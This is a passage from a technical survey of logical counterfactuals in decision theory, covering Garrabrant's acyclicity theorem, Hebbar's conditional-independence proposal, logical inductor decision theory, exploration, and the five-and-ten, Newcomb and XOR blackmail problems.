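Many theories of counterfactuals select the best world in which the supposition holds. In this framework, C maximises a score if C(φ) always scores higher than every other world that contains φ. Other theories trace the effects of the supposition through a graph. C follows a graph if we can trace every difference between C(φ) and the actual world back to φ along the arrows, through sentences whose truth values also differ. Sentences may share a node if supposing any of them leads to the same world. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no path along its arrows returns to its starting point.

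A cycle in C is a list of sentences φ₁, …, φₙ in which each sentence holds in the world we reach by supposing the next one, and the last holds in the world we reach by supposing the first. The cycle is nontrivial if these worlds are not all the same. Garrabrant proves that four conditions are equivalent:

1. C maximises some score.
2. C follows some acyclic graph.
3. C has no nontrivial cycle.
4. C always picks the top world under some partial order, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs of worlds uncompared.

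The program for Newcomb's problem gives a small example. Suppose that A() in fact returns 1, so that box B is full and U() returns 1,000,000. Consider three false sentences and ignore all others:

- T: "A() returns 2"
- E: "box B is empty"
- K: "U() returns 1,000"

If we reason forwards from each supposition, C looks like this:

| Supposition | Which of T, E and K hold | A score that works |
|---|---|---|
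| None (the actual world) | None | 4 |
| K | K | 3 |
| E | E | 2 |
| T | T, E and K | 1 |

If we suppose T, the box is empty and the payoff changes. If we suppose E, the output stays at 1, so the payoff would be nothing and K stays false. The other four combinations of the sentences score 0. The world for E then has the highest score of all the worlds that contain E, and the same is true of K and T. C also follows a graph with arrows from T to E, E to K and T to K.

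Changing one entry can create a nontrivial cycle. Someone might reason that a payoff of $1,000 (K) could only have come from taking both boxes (T), but forget to make box B empty (E) in the supposed world. Supposing K then gives a world with K and T but without E. T holds in the world for K, and K holds in the world for T, but the two worlds differ over E. No score can produce this cycle, because the world for K would have to score higher, given that both worlds contain K, and the world for T would also have to score higher, given that both contain T. A graph would need a path from T to K and another path back.

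If the person had also emptied the box, the worlds for K and T would have been the same and the cycle would have been trivial. The theorem therefore allows reasoning from a payoff back to an action when both suppositions lead to the same world.

The proof goes round the four conditions in order:

- **From a score to a graph.** Make one node for each world that C reaches, and place each sentence at the node of its own world. Draw arrows from lower-scoring worlds to higher-scoring ones, and from every other node to the actual world. If a false sentence ψ holds in C(φ), then C(φ) and C(ψ) both contain ψ. Either they are the same world or C(ψ) scores higher, in which case an arrow runs from φ to ψ. If a true sentence fails in C(φ), the arrow to the actual world accounts for it.
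- **From a graph to the absence of cycles.** If one sentence in a cycle is true, they all are, and all the worlds are the actual world. If they are all false, the graph has a path to each sentence from the next one in the list. Together these paths form a loop, which an acyclic graph cannot contain unless all the sentences share a node. In that case their worlds are the same.
- **From the absence of cycles to an order.** Rank C(φ) above every other world that contains φ. Only a loop of worlds could prevent this from being an order, and such a loop would be a nontrivial cycle.
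- **From an order to a score.** There are only countably many sentences, so we can list the worlds that C reaches and give them numbers one at a time, fitting each new number between those of the worlds above and below it.

### What one cycle would refute

A single nontrivial cycle among the correct counterfactuals would rule out every account that picks the world with the best score or uses an acyclic graph. The simplest case would be two sentences that are clearly counterfactual consequences of each other but lead to different worlds. Garrabrant ends by asking whether such a cycle exists.

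Programs that reason about each other are a natural place to look for cycles. Suppose two programs cooperate because each can prove that the other will. If the first defected, the second would too, and vice versa. But this cycle is trivial if both suppositions lead to the same world, in which both programs defect and nothing else differs. To refute the graphs, someone would have to find a further fact that changes under one supposition but not the other.

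Even then, the problem might be the assumption that supposing a given sentence leads to only one world. The imagined jump from the tenth-floor window led to different worlds in different conversations. One critic of functional decision theory argues that mathematical suppositions work the same way, because what we treat as upstream depends on the question we ask. An apparent cycle could then come from switching questions partway through the reasoning.

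The equivalence also weakens when probabilities replace definite truth values. A comment under the post describes a version in which a graph still guarantees a score, but the converse no longer holds.

The theorem does not help us choose among graphs, because some very bad counterfactuals satisfy all four conditions. For example, let C add the false sentence φ to the actual world and change nothing else. This function has no nontrivial cycle, but when an agent uses it to suppose that A() returns 2, box B stays full and "A() returns 1" remains true. At the other extreme, let C send every false sentence to the world that contains all sentences. This function has no nontrivial cycle either, since all false sentences lead to the same world, but it is useless for making decisions.

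The graph in the proof also does not show how to arrange logical facts. It puts all true sentences at one node, downstream of every false supposition, so it does not separate the consistency of PA from the agent's payoff. One commenter suggests reading the score as the time when a world first diverges from the actual one. This makes the theorem more intuitive, but it does not rank facts without dates.

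### Arrows from proofs

Another commenter on Garrabrant's post suggests taking the arrows from a theorem prover, a program that derives theorems one after another. Each theorem gets arrows from the sentences that directly precede it in its first proof. If we suppose that a false sentence φ is true, only sentences downstream of "not φ" may change.

This method works well when the first proof follows the program's execution. In Newcomb's problem, the prover would derive the output of A(), then the contents of box B, then the payoff, and the arrows would point the way a programmer expects. The method would also place the result of an agent's proof search upstream of its action, which would block the backward step in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. However, if the prover first derived "box B is full" in some other way and then used it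 to derive the output of A(), the arrow would point from the box's contents to the output.

The commenter also points out that false sentences are not in this graph, although we need to know which of them would become true if φ were true. We could run the prover again with φ as an extra axiom, but once it derives a contradiction, the new graph no longer resembles the old one.

General statements also cause problems. A prover may establish by algebra that (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1 for every n, and separately calculate that 4² = 16. If 4² were 17, the general statement should become false, because it would fail for n = 3. But its proof did not use the calculation, so the general statement is not downstream of 4² = 16 in the graph and stays true.

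A different forum proposal lists the properties the relation should have and leaves its definition for later. The notation X △→ Y means "X derives Y", or that Y is true because X is. No fact derives itself, no two facts derive each other, and if X derives Y and Y derives Z, then X derives Z. Surgery on a fact reverses the truth value of everything it derives and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, 17 is prime because it has no factors other than 1 and itself, so supposing that 2 divides 17 makes 17 composite. Supposing that 17 is composite does not affect 2 + 2 = 4.

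These rules ensure that the graph has no loops, but many relations satisfy them. Readers suggested defining "X derives Y" as "there is a proof of Y from X". That definition breaks the second rule, because equivalent sentences can each be proved from the other. The reversal rule is also too simple. "2 or 3 divides 12" is true for two reasons, so it should remain true if we suppose that 2 does not divide 12. The proposal's author recognised that such combinations need separate treatment and left that for later.

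A commenter on Garrabrant's post noticed a more basic mismatch between proofs and arrows. Many rules of inference need several premises, but an arrow connects only two sentences. For example, we can infer B from A together with "if A then B", but not from either alone. In an ordinary causal graph, several arrows can enter one node because the node has a rule for combining its inputs. When arrows represent proofs, two incoming arrows could mean that the conclusion needs both premises, or that it has two separate proofs. If one premise becomes false, the conclusion loses its support in the first case but not in the second. The objection does not affect the theorem, whose arrows need not stand for inferences.

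One attempt to avoid the problem rewrites logic so that every rule has a single premise and turns a sentence into an equivalent one. A proof is then a path from a trivial truth to the theorem. But every step is reversible, so the connections have no direction. Changing a single sentence also achieves little, because the same proofs can go through its double negation, so the proposal changes a set of sentences that together block every proof of the fact in question. Its author could not find a rule for choosing this set when the agent supposes just one sentence.

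### Arrows from conditional independence

Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (March 2026), where FDT stands for functional decision theory, looks for direction in an agent's probabilities instead. An agent with limited time is uncertain about many mathematical facts, so it can assign them joint probabilities. Two facts are independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third fact if they are independent once the agent knows the third. Causal graphs encode such patterns. For example, if X affects Y only through Z, X and Y are independent given Z.

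Suppose an agent has not yet worked out N, a large whole number that results from a long calculation, and treats its remainders as equally likely. The probability that 4 divides N is 1/4, that 6 does is 1/6, and that both do is 1/12. This is twice the product of the first two probabilities, so the two facts are dependent. If the agent learns that N is even, the probabilities become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The third is now the product of the first two, so the two facts are independent given evenness. We can draw this as a graph with an arrow from evenness to each of the other two facts.

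Hebbar proposes that the agent start with an intuitive guess at the graph, check it against the conditional independences, and revise it until it matches them. Hebbar acknowledges that a proper formal theory would have to work without the guess.

The obvious objection is that several graphs can fit the same independences. In the example, the arrows could equally run from divisibility by 4 to evenness and then to divisibility by 6, or in the reverse direction. According to a theorem in *Graphical modelling*, two acyclic graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of nodes and have the same places where arrows from two unconnected nodes meet. The probabilities therefore exclude only the graph in which both arrows point at evenness. With only two facts, such as the agent's output and the contents of box B, the probabilities cannot exclude either direction.

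Hebbar has two replies. The philosophical one is that conditional independences are "the only actual content of causality that I care about", so a difference that does not affect them does not matter. This seems hard to accept for an agent that performs surgery on the graph, because reversing the arrow between the output and the box changes which action the agent should take.

The other reply is that real causal graphs contain so many variables that some independence between them will probably reveal the direction of causation. Newcomb's problem supports this up to a point. Suppose the predictor's machine reverses her prediction 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the agent initially assigns equal probability to taking one box and taking two. If the agent learns that box B is full, the probability that it one-boxes rises to 99%. If it then learns that the machine malfunctioned,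 the probability falls to zero. The malfunction and the agent's output were independent before the agent knew about the box and dependent afterwards. This happens when two arrows meet at a node, in this case the box, so the box cannot be upstream of the output.

The same pattern would also appear if the output and the prediction had a common source, as in the earlier case where the predictor checks the theorem on which the agent's decision depends instead of running the agent's code. If the agent could sometimes slip between proving the theorem and acting on it, we could distinguish the two cases, because the prediction would reflect the slip only if it came from the output. But if the theorem, the output and the prediction always agree, each determines the other two, so every pair is independent given the third. The output could then be a cause of the prediction, or the theorem could be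 a cause of both. Hebbar's reply therefore fails for exactly the perfectly reliable programs that made the problem hard, unless the agent is unsure about some of the steps that connect the theorem, the output and the prediction.

Scientists who infer causal graphs from data often settle such questions by experiment. In one case, biologists changed the level of a protein and confirmed that the proteins downstream of it changed while those upstream did not. Nobody can run this kind of experiment on logical facts, because the output of a fixed function can't be changed.

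### Probabilities for facts already known

The method also works only while the agent is uncertain about the facts. Once it is certain of the output and the prediction, both have probability one, and it can no longer examine how one depends on the other. The agent would have to go back to probabilities it held before it knew the facts. For instance, it could use those from an earlier day of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences.

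To avoid artificial ignorance, Hebbar also suggests measuring dependence by shared information. For two strings X and Y, the standard measure is

I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the string or strings. The strings are dependent if describing them together is shorter than describing them separately. Mathematical facts would be dependent if their shortest proofs shared structure. If two theorems each needed a proof of 100 lines, but 60 of those lines were a common lemma, a joint proof would take 140 lines instead of 200. This measure works even when both proofs are known.

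It is symmetric, so direction would still have to come from the pattern among three or more facts. A commenter also pointed out that it detects only positive dependence, because having a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove. Probabilities, however, can also represent one fact making another less likely.

Hebbar would replace proofs with heuristic arguments, because we are often confident of mathematical claims that we cannot prove. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have tried to develop a formal language for these arguments, which combines logical steps with statistical ones, such as treating two quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a sceptic who worked on the idea during about three months at ARC, argues that the programme shifts between a modest claim and a much more ambitious one. Hebbar has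 not yet checked whether graphs built from heuristic arguments match our intuitions about which logical facts cause which.

### Four kinds of surgery

An agent with the right graph still needs to know how to operate on it. *Operationalizing FDT* shows this with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent is stranded in the desert. A driver who can predict the agent perfectly will take it to town only if it will pay her once it arrives. Being saved is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. The agent is now in town and must decide whether to pay.

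The arrow from "my algorithm pays" to "I am in town" runs from the decision to something the agent has already observed. In an ordinary causal graph this does not happen, because everything downstream of an action lies in the future. When the agent supposes that its algorithm does not pay, it must therefore decide whether to keep believing that it is in town. It must also decide whether to cut the arrows into the decision. Hebbar sets out the four combinations:

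| | Keep observations of downstream facts | Forget observations of downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Refuses to pay; this is evidential decision theory (EDT) | Pays |

An agent that keeps its observation compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for refusing, so it refuses. The driver would have foreseen this and left it in the desert with nothing. An agent that forgets the observation compares 999 for paying with 0 for refusing, so it pays. Both verdicts assume that the agent has not already committed to paying. Hebbar allows that someone could reject this reasoning and hold that only such a commitment justifies paying.

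Hebbar uses a case called logical XOR blackmail to examine whether to cut the incoming arrows, a question the hitchhiker case leaves open. Early in life, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of your death. An agent that leaves the incoming arrows in place treats burning the money as evidence that it will live, so it burns the $10, while an agent that cuts them keeps the money. Hebbar is undecided between the two, and doubts that anyone could find such a proof unless the burning and the death had some logical connection.

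Letting one decision stand for every copy of the agent can lead to double-counting. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a subject once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. If she treats waking as evidence, she gives tails odds of 2 to 1. If she also assumes her choice settles the bet at both awakenings, she doubles the weight of tails again and bets at 4 to 1. EDT has the same problem, and Hebbar borrows a fix from it in which the agent never updates its probabilities on observations but may still update on logical arguments. The agent may then learn from a sum it does in its head, but not from the same sum shown on a calculator. Hebbar calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly, but does not know of a better one.

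## How would an agent decide by a logical inductor's prices, and what goes wrong?

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent can perform every computation relevant to its decision. An agent that must act before finishing those computations needs probabilities for mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. A logical inductor supplies these probabilities as market prices. By definition, no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit those prices without limit.

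A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of $0.30 amounts to a probability of 30%. Prices change each day as a theorem prover settles more sentences. The trading strategies, or traders, gain and lose wealth on their bets, and in the usual construction wealthier traders have more influence on prices. Traders can also bet on one sentence given another through conditional contracts, which refund the bet if the condition turns out false.

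### Reading off the best action

Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) is the rule to choose the action with the highest expected utility at a logical inductor's conditional prices. It applies to a series of similar decisions, one a day. On day n, an agent program A_n makes the decision as follows:

1. It fixes a utility quantity U_n, a number that depends on its action and its surroundings.
2. For each action a, it reads from the day's prices the expected value of U_n given that A_n returns a.
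3. It takes the action with the highest expected value.

If U_n can take only a few values u, the calculation in step 2 is

E_n(U_n | A_n = a) = Σ u · P_n(A_n = a and U_n = u) / P_n(A_n = a)

where P_n gives the price of a sentence on day n. Suppose that U_n is either 0 or 1, that "A_n returns 10" costs $0.40, and that "A_n returns 10 and U_n is 1" costs $0.30. The expected utility of returning 10 is then 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

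This is the formula of evidential decision theory (EDT), applied to mathematical sentences. The agent can condition on each of its possible outputs because the inductor must set the day's prices before A_n, which reads them, finishes running. The method requires neither a graph of logical dependence nor a proof about the agent. The hope is that, after many earlier agents have acted, the traders will have learned what outcome each action leads to.

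### A false belief that nothing tests

Garrabrant (2017) describes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* how this hope can fail in a priced version of the five-and-ten problem. The utility is U_n = A_n / 10, so taking the five is worth 0.5 and taking the ten is worth 1. The agent is this program:

```
def A_n():
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10): return 5
    return 10
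```

Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It spends everything on conditional contracts that hold the expected utility of taking the five near 0.5 and that of taking the ten near 0, so the agent takes the five. The trader's bets about the five are accurate, so they lose nothing. Its bets about the ten are badly wrong, but the market refunds them because the agent did not take the ten. The trader still has all its money and can do the same thing the next day.

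Better-informed traders cannot profit from the mistake. One of them could pay a cent for a contract that would return a dollar if the agent took the ten, but the agent takes the five and the trader gets the cent back. Since nobody can exploit the false price, it is compatible with the definition of a logical inductor. Garrabrant concludes that there is a logical inductor with which the agent converges to taking the five. (He assumes that the market learns each day's result by the next day. If results take longer, the rich trader can use the same trick on a sparser series of days.)

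The five-and-ten agent that searched for proofs had a similar problem, except that its bad conditional was a theorem. Here the conditional price is wrong, and it stays uncorrected because the agent's choice prevents anyone from testing it.

The result shows that some logical inductor misleads the agent, but leaves open whether most would. When a reader asked whether the rich trader was representative of the difficulty, another commenter replied that researchers often have to consider the worst case because they can rarely analyse these markets' dynamics precisely. The same discussion produced a fix for this example. If the inductor prices every proven sentence at $1 and respects the rules of propositional logic, the easy proof that taking the ten yields 1 will correct the conditional price. The example therefore stands in for harder decisions, where the agent cannot prove the consequences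 in time and has to generalise from experience.

Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do* gives an example in which experience matters more. An agent always wins if it goes left and wins half the time if it goes right. If the market initially prices a win at about one half given right and about zero given left, the agent may go right forever. A listener compared this agent to a robot that Gary Drescher discusses in a book. The robot never crosses an empty street because it has never found out whether crossing would get it run over.

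### Exploration

The usual fix is exploration, which means taking an action that does not look best to learn its results. Garrabrant adds two lines to the program. If the price of "A_n returns 5" is below a small number ε, the agent takes the five, and if the price of "A_n returns 10" is below ε, it takes the ten. Otherwise it compares expected utilities as before.

These lines make the agent behave as if it sometimes chose at random, although it has no source of randomness. If the price of "A_n returns 10" stayed below ε, the agent would take the ten every day, and traders could grow rich by buying cheap shares that always paid out. If the price stayed well above ε while the agent kept taking the five, traders could grow rich by selling. The price therefore has to stay near ε. The agent explores the ten on about a fraction ε of days, and no efficient trader can reliably predict which days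 those will be.

The rich trader now loses money whenever the agent explores the ten, because a contract it sold for almost nothing pays a dollar. The trader eventually runs out of money, other traders correct the price, and the agent takes the ten on all but about a fraction ε of days.

One reader suggested adding traders who would hold the probability of each action above ε, so that the agent would not have to take it. This would not work, because the market refunds a conditional bet unless its condition comes true, however likely the traders thought it was. The repair resembles the chicken rule, except that a low price triggers the action instead of a proof. Under the chicken rule the agent only threatens to take the action, but a logical inductor has to learn from actions that agents have taken. When a listener at the talk objected to the rule, Garrabrant agreed that it was "pretty awful",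 though he knew of nothing better. Designers of prediction markets for human decisions have considered randomising for the same reason.

Exploration is dangerous because some actions are disastrous. An agent that makes a million decisions and explores a ruinous action one time in a thousand will take it about a thousand times.

Garrabrant considers another drawback more serious. The agent can now take the same action either because it looks best or because an exploration line triggered it, and the consequences may differ. For example, the two routes can differ in how long they take to run and in how predictable they make the action.

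### When the prediction matters more than the act

Garrabrant's second example changes only the payoff:

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000

The agent still gets slightly more for taking the ten, but it gets far more if the market predicted it would take the five. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has the same information as the agent, since both use the same prices.

Write p for P_n(A_n = 5), and multiply the utilities by 1,000 to make them easier to read. Traders can see p when they bet, and exploration gives them experience of both actions, so they learn that:

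- taking the five brings 5 + 100p
- taking the ten brings 10 + 100p

The ten is better by 5 for every value of p. The agent takes it whenever it is not exploring, so p falls to about ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent averages about 11 a day, while an agent that took the five on 99% of days would average about 104.

Exploration cannot reveal this, because the market sets p without knowing whether the agent will explore. If the agent nearly always took the five, the rare days it took the ten would pay a little more, and it would learn to switch to the ten. If it nearly always took the ten, its rare fives would pay a little less, and it would learn to keep taking the ten. Either way, it learns accurately what one unexpected act brings, but not the value of being an agent that reliably takes the five. As Demski (2017) writes in *Predictable Exploration*, an agent that explores learns only what happens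 when it takes an action unpredictably.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful agent that tries to imitate the first one. Suppose both begin by cooperating. When the first agent explores defection, its opponent hasn't foreseen this and cooperates, so the first agent gets a better result and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, but the first agent sees no connection between that change and any particular choice it makes.

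This difficulty would disappear if the predictor were much stronger and could tell when the agent was about to explore. But in Garrabrant's second obstacle, an agent facing such a predictor still loses because it acts on information it would have done better to ignore.

### Evidential and causal versions

Abram Demski has compared two forms of the exploring agent, one meant to follow EDT and the other causal decision theory (CDT). Both use a sentence S_n that refers to its own price: S_n is true exactly when its price on day n is below ε. The agent explores when S_n is true, and then takes whichever action it least expects of itself. In the long run it takes each action at least ε/m of the time, where m is the number of actions. When S_n is false, the agents choose as follows:

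| | Takes the action with the highest |
|---|---|
| LIEDT, the evidential version | E_n(U_n given A_n = a) |
| LICDT, the causal version | E_n(U_n given A_n = a and S_n) |

LIEDT is LIDT with exploration. An LICDT agent considers only what happened when it took the action by exploring. The idea comes from randomised trials. An action chosen by something like a coin toss should not be correlated with facts causally prior to it, so whatever regularly follows the action should be an effect of it.

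In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, a full box is worth 10, and taking only that box means giving up 1. The predictor fills the box with probability p, the market's price for "the agent one-boxes". Both agents learn that one-boxing yields 10p − 1 and two-boxing yields 10p, so both two-box and get almost nothing. An agent that reliably one-boxed would get about 9.

That is the expected answer from a causal agent, but EDT is supposed to take one box. The usual EDT calculation treats the act as evidence about the prediction, which requires the agent to be unsure what sort of agent it is. LIEDT is not unsure, because its market has learned how often it one-boxes. The predictor knows nothing more, so on any given day the act adds no information about what is in the box.

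This is a form of ratifiability, a condition that Richard Jeffrey proposed to make EDT agree with CDT where the two conflict. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that expects to choose it. If Demski's agent expects to one-box, it should expect a full box, but two-boxing would then bring 1 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable because it also brings 1 more when the agent expects to two-box.

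Some problems have no ratifiable action. In matching pennies against an opponent with some skill at predicting the agent, settling on either heads or tails makes the other better. Only an even mixture is stable. An agent that uses a logical inductor can end up with such a mixture without planning to, because any predictable lean towards one side makes the other more attractive.

Other kinds of learning agent behave this way too. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience, in problems like Newcomb's. They prove that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given the policy itself. In Garrabrant's example, almost always taking the five yields about 104 but is not ratifiable, so learning from experience leads the agent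 away from that policy.

The result changes if the predictor knows the action for certain, including explored actions. The payoff is then 9 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing every day, and both agents one-box. LICDT does so because the content of the box followed the action in all its experiments. So these agents' choices depend on whether the predictor knows more about the action than the agent does, whichever of the two theories the agent is meant to follow. Demski proves that LIEDT and LICDT converge to the same behaviour when the payoff depends only on the action taken, in the same way every day, and no two actions have the same payoff. He conjectures a similar result for a wider class of problems.

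### XOR Blackmail

A problem about blackmail shows that exploration can also mislead the causal version. There is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the agent 2. A blackmailer can predict both the disaster and what the agent will do. She sends a letter demanding 1 if exactly one of these is true (an "exclusive or", or XOR): the disaster is happening, or the agent will pay when it gets the letter. The agent knows her rule, and paying does nothing to prevent the disaster.

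An agent that always pays gets a letter on the 99% of days without a disaster, so on average it loses 0.99 to the blackmailer and 0.02 to disasters. An agent that never pays gets a letter only when there is a disaster, and loses 0.02 on average. Refusing is the better policy, and CDT is supposed to recommend it.

LICDT pays. On the days when it received a letter and explored, a disaster always occurred when it refused and never when it paid. Given a letter, it therefore expects to lose 1 by paying and 2 by refusing.

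These experiments fail as randomised trials because the blackmailer foresees the explored actions and uses them to decide when to write. The agent looks only at days with letters. On those days, paying and disaster never occur together, even if they are unrelated over all days taken together. It is as if a doctor tested a drug but read only those patient files that an accomplice had picked out to make the drug look effective. (An agent facing a blackmailer who knows no more about its action than it does would refuse.)

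Demski tentatively draws a rule about direction from cases like these. If learning some fact would change the probability that an agent assigns to its own action, the agent must treat that fact as downstream of the action. This puts an infallible prediction downstream. It leaves the smoker's lesion upstream if the agent already knows what it will decide, since learning about the lesion then doesn't change that probability. But once a letter has arrived, an agent that learned there was a disaster would conclude that it is going to refuse, so the rule also puts the disaster downstream. This is backward enforcement again, and the direction is wrong because paying cannot change whether the disaster happens.

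Demski later found that the agents can also refuse to pay, for what he calls a terrible reason. Suppose the disaster is much rarer than exploration, and an agent explores by doing something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. If the agent often paid, nearly all its letters would come because it was about to pay. On seeing a letter, it would then be almost certain that it would pay, which would trigger exploration and make it refuse. The agent therefore mostly refuses.

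The same mechanism hurts the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. Seeing a full box makes the agent almost certain that it will one-box, so it explores by taking both. The predictor foresees this, and after a finite number of full boxes the agent sees only empty ones.

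### Scoring traders on the action taken

A different approach is to change what traders predict. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposes to give each trader a possible action as an input. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) The agent then proceeds in four steps:

1. It works out which actions its predecessors took on all earlier days, and how well each trader predicted the results.
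2. For each action a that it could take today, it asks the traders to bet as if a were the action, and computes a separate set of prices P_n[a].
3. It uses P_n[a] to calculate the expected utility of a, and takes the action with the highest figure.
4. The traders gain or lose only on the bets they made for the action that the agent really took.

Each day's prices for the action taken that day together form a logical inductor. The agent never has to divide by the small probability of an action it is unlikely to take. A trader might also do well by learning a general rule that connects actions with outcomes, and that rule would apply to untaken actions too.

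But the scheme does not require traders to learn such a rule. A rich trader could predict a payoff of 0.5 if the agent takes the five and 0 if it takes the ten. The agent would then take the five, so only the accurate prediction would count. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a natural baseline.

### Exploring less and less

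If the agent has to explore, it could do so less often as it learns. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), a forum post that credits the idea to Garrabrant, requires enough total exploration to bankrupt any trader who keeps betting against good actions. The probability of exploring must also fall towards zero, so that the agent eventually stops giving up value.

An agent that explores with a constant probability ε explores enough, but the probability never falls. A probability of 2⁻ⁿ on day n does fall, but these probabilities add up to 1, so the agent explores only finitely often, and a rich enough trader can survive the losses. A probability of 1/n seems to meet both requirements, because it falls towards zero while the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

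But suppose the most important decisions fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a malicious trader bets only on those days. The probabilities of exploration on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which again add up to only 1. In the discussion of *What Would I Do*, Garrabrant notes that any exploration rate that falls to zero and is quick to compute fails in the same way, because a trader can always pick a sparse enough set of days.

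The solution is to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that an efficient trader could pick out. The agent gives each such set X a positive weight w(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. On day n it explores with probability

ε_n = Σ w(X) · X_n

where X_n is 1/k if day n is the kth day in X, and 0 if it is not in X. If the powers of two have a weight of 0.01, for example, the agent explores with probability at least 0.01/k on the kth of them. These probabilities add up to infinity, so a trader who bets only on those days will still go bankrupt. Meanwhile the overall probability ε_n falls to zero.

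*A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* (2018) objects that delayed results may undermine the natural proof that the agent keeps exploring. The proof imagines a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores today" and would make unlimited money if exploration ever stopped. If results arrive very late, this trader may run up unlimited debts while it waits. If it limits its bets to stay solvent, it may trade too rarely to make unlimited profits, because the shares are worth less and less. The objection was later withdrawn as not really an issue, because it is enough for each set of days to contain a series whose results arrive in good time.

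Vanishing exploration still requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, so it does not protect against an action that would destroy everything the first time it is tried. It does not help with predictors either. In Garrabrant's example, the ten remains better by 5 however small ε becomes, and the market's expectation of the five now falls all the way to zero.

### Exploring early, and hiding the action

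Demski's *Predictable Exploration* tries to let predictors foresee which actions the agent will explore. The agent could decide whether to explore by using the inductor from an earlier day, so that anyone who has computed for longer can predict the result. But the agent's current market can predict it too, and then gives the other actions almost no probability, which was the original problem. Predictability can also hurt the agent in games, since openly committing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma gives the other player a reason to defect. Demski suggests exploring whole policies, such as cooperating slightly more often than the agent expects its opponent to.

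*Logical Counterfactuals and Differential Privacy* tries to use early exploration without losing later knowledge. Its starting point is a problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Here the predictor uses the previous day's prices:

U_n = 1,000,000 · P_(n−1)(A_n = 1) + 1,000 if A_n = 2

The agent gets up to $1,000,000 for being expected to one-box and an extra $1,000 for two-boxing. Under ordinary exploration, when the agent two-boxes, the predictor usually didn't expect it, so two-boxing appears to bring $1,001,000 and the agent learns to do it. If the agent instead decides on some much earlier day k whether to explore, and uses that day's prices to estimate the value of an action it is very unlikely to take, the predictor can foresee the exploration. Two-boxing then appears to bring only $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

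Deciding by day k's prices goes wrong because they leave out everything learned since. Suppose the agent gets an extra $1,000,000 if it two-boxes and a sentence X is true. X works like a coin toss whose result the agent knows but the predictor does not. The agent should two-box exactly when X is true. If it follows this rule, the predictor puts the probability of one-boxing at one half, so on a day when X is false, one-boxing is worth $500,000. But the agent wrongly two-boxes on such a day, because it estimates the value of two-boxing from day k's prices, set when X was still uncertain, and gets $1,000 plus half of $1,000,000, or $501,000.

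The proposed repair combines the two states of knowledge. A variable Y carries as much current information as possible but reveals nothing about the action, a requirement that the post borrows from differential privacy, the study of how to release useful information without exposing particular facts. The agent takes the value of each action from day k for every possible value of Y, then weights those values by today's probabilities:

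E_n(U | A = a) = Σ E_k(U | A = a, exploring, Y = y) · P_n(Y = y | exploring)

In the example, Y can be the truth value of X. When X is false, two-boxing is now worth $1,000 and one-boxing $500,000, so the agent correctly one-boxes. When X is true, two-boxing is worth $1,501,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so the agent correctly two-boxes.

The post also claimed as a theorem that, for a broad class of problems, some logical inductor would let such an agent do nearly as well as the best constant action. The proof sketch gave the inductor a rich trader that kept the price of the best action high. This is the earlier trick, used here to help the agent, and it shows only that a suitable inductor exists.

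The author later added a notice that the article has major flaws and that its theorem and examples need a different measure of how much information Y carries. The author also concedes that a great deal depends on which facts go into Y, and that including enough of them is not sufficient. This concession seems more damaging than the technical error. Whatever goes into Y keeps its actual value while the agent considers different actions, so choosing its contents means deciding which facts do not depend on the action. The inductor was supposed to learn which facts those are, and the author had hoped that traders would eventually work out Y for themselves.

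*An environment for studying counterfactuals* presents a family of test problems with exploration built in, but a commenter on the post questions the reliance on exploration. The commenter argues that a good decision should not require a trembling hand, because an agent that is still thinking is already unsure what it will do and might yet find a good argument for any of its options. One reader agreed that exploration is a hack but was happy to rely on it for now. Another objection was that nearly all the standard algorithms for choosing repeatedly among slot machines try levers that look inferior. The reply was that exploration is reasonable there because early results help with later choices, but it is a hack when its only purpose in a single decision is to give the counterfactuals a value. Agents that use logical inductors fall between these cases. They face a series of decisions and learn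 from earlier ones, but what they learn about an action by exploring need not be true when they choose it deliberately.

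## What do prediction markets used for decisions show?

Some human prediction markets refund bets in the same way as a logical inductor's conditional contracts. Economists studied how these refunds affect decisions well before anyone proposed logical inductor decision theory (LIDT), and found that traders can profit by misleading the decision-maker. Even when traders are honest, a conditional price can differ from the effect of choosing an option, which causal decision theory (CDT) uses to evaluate that option.

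### Hanson's proposal

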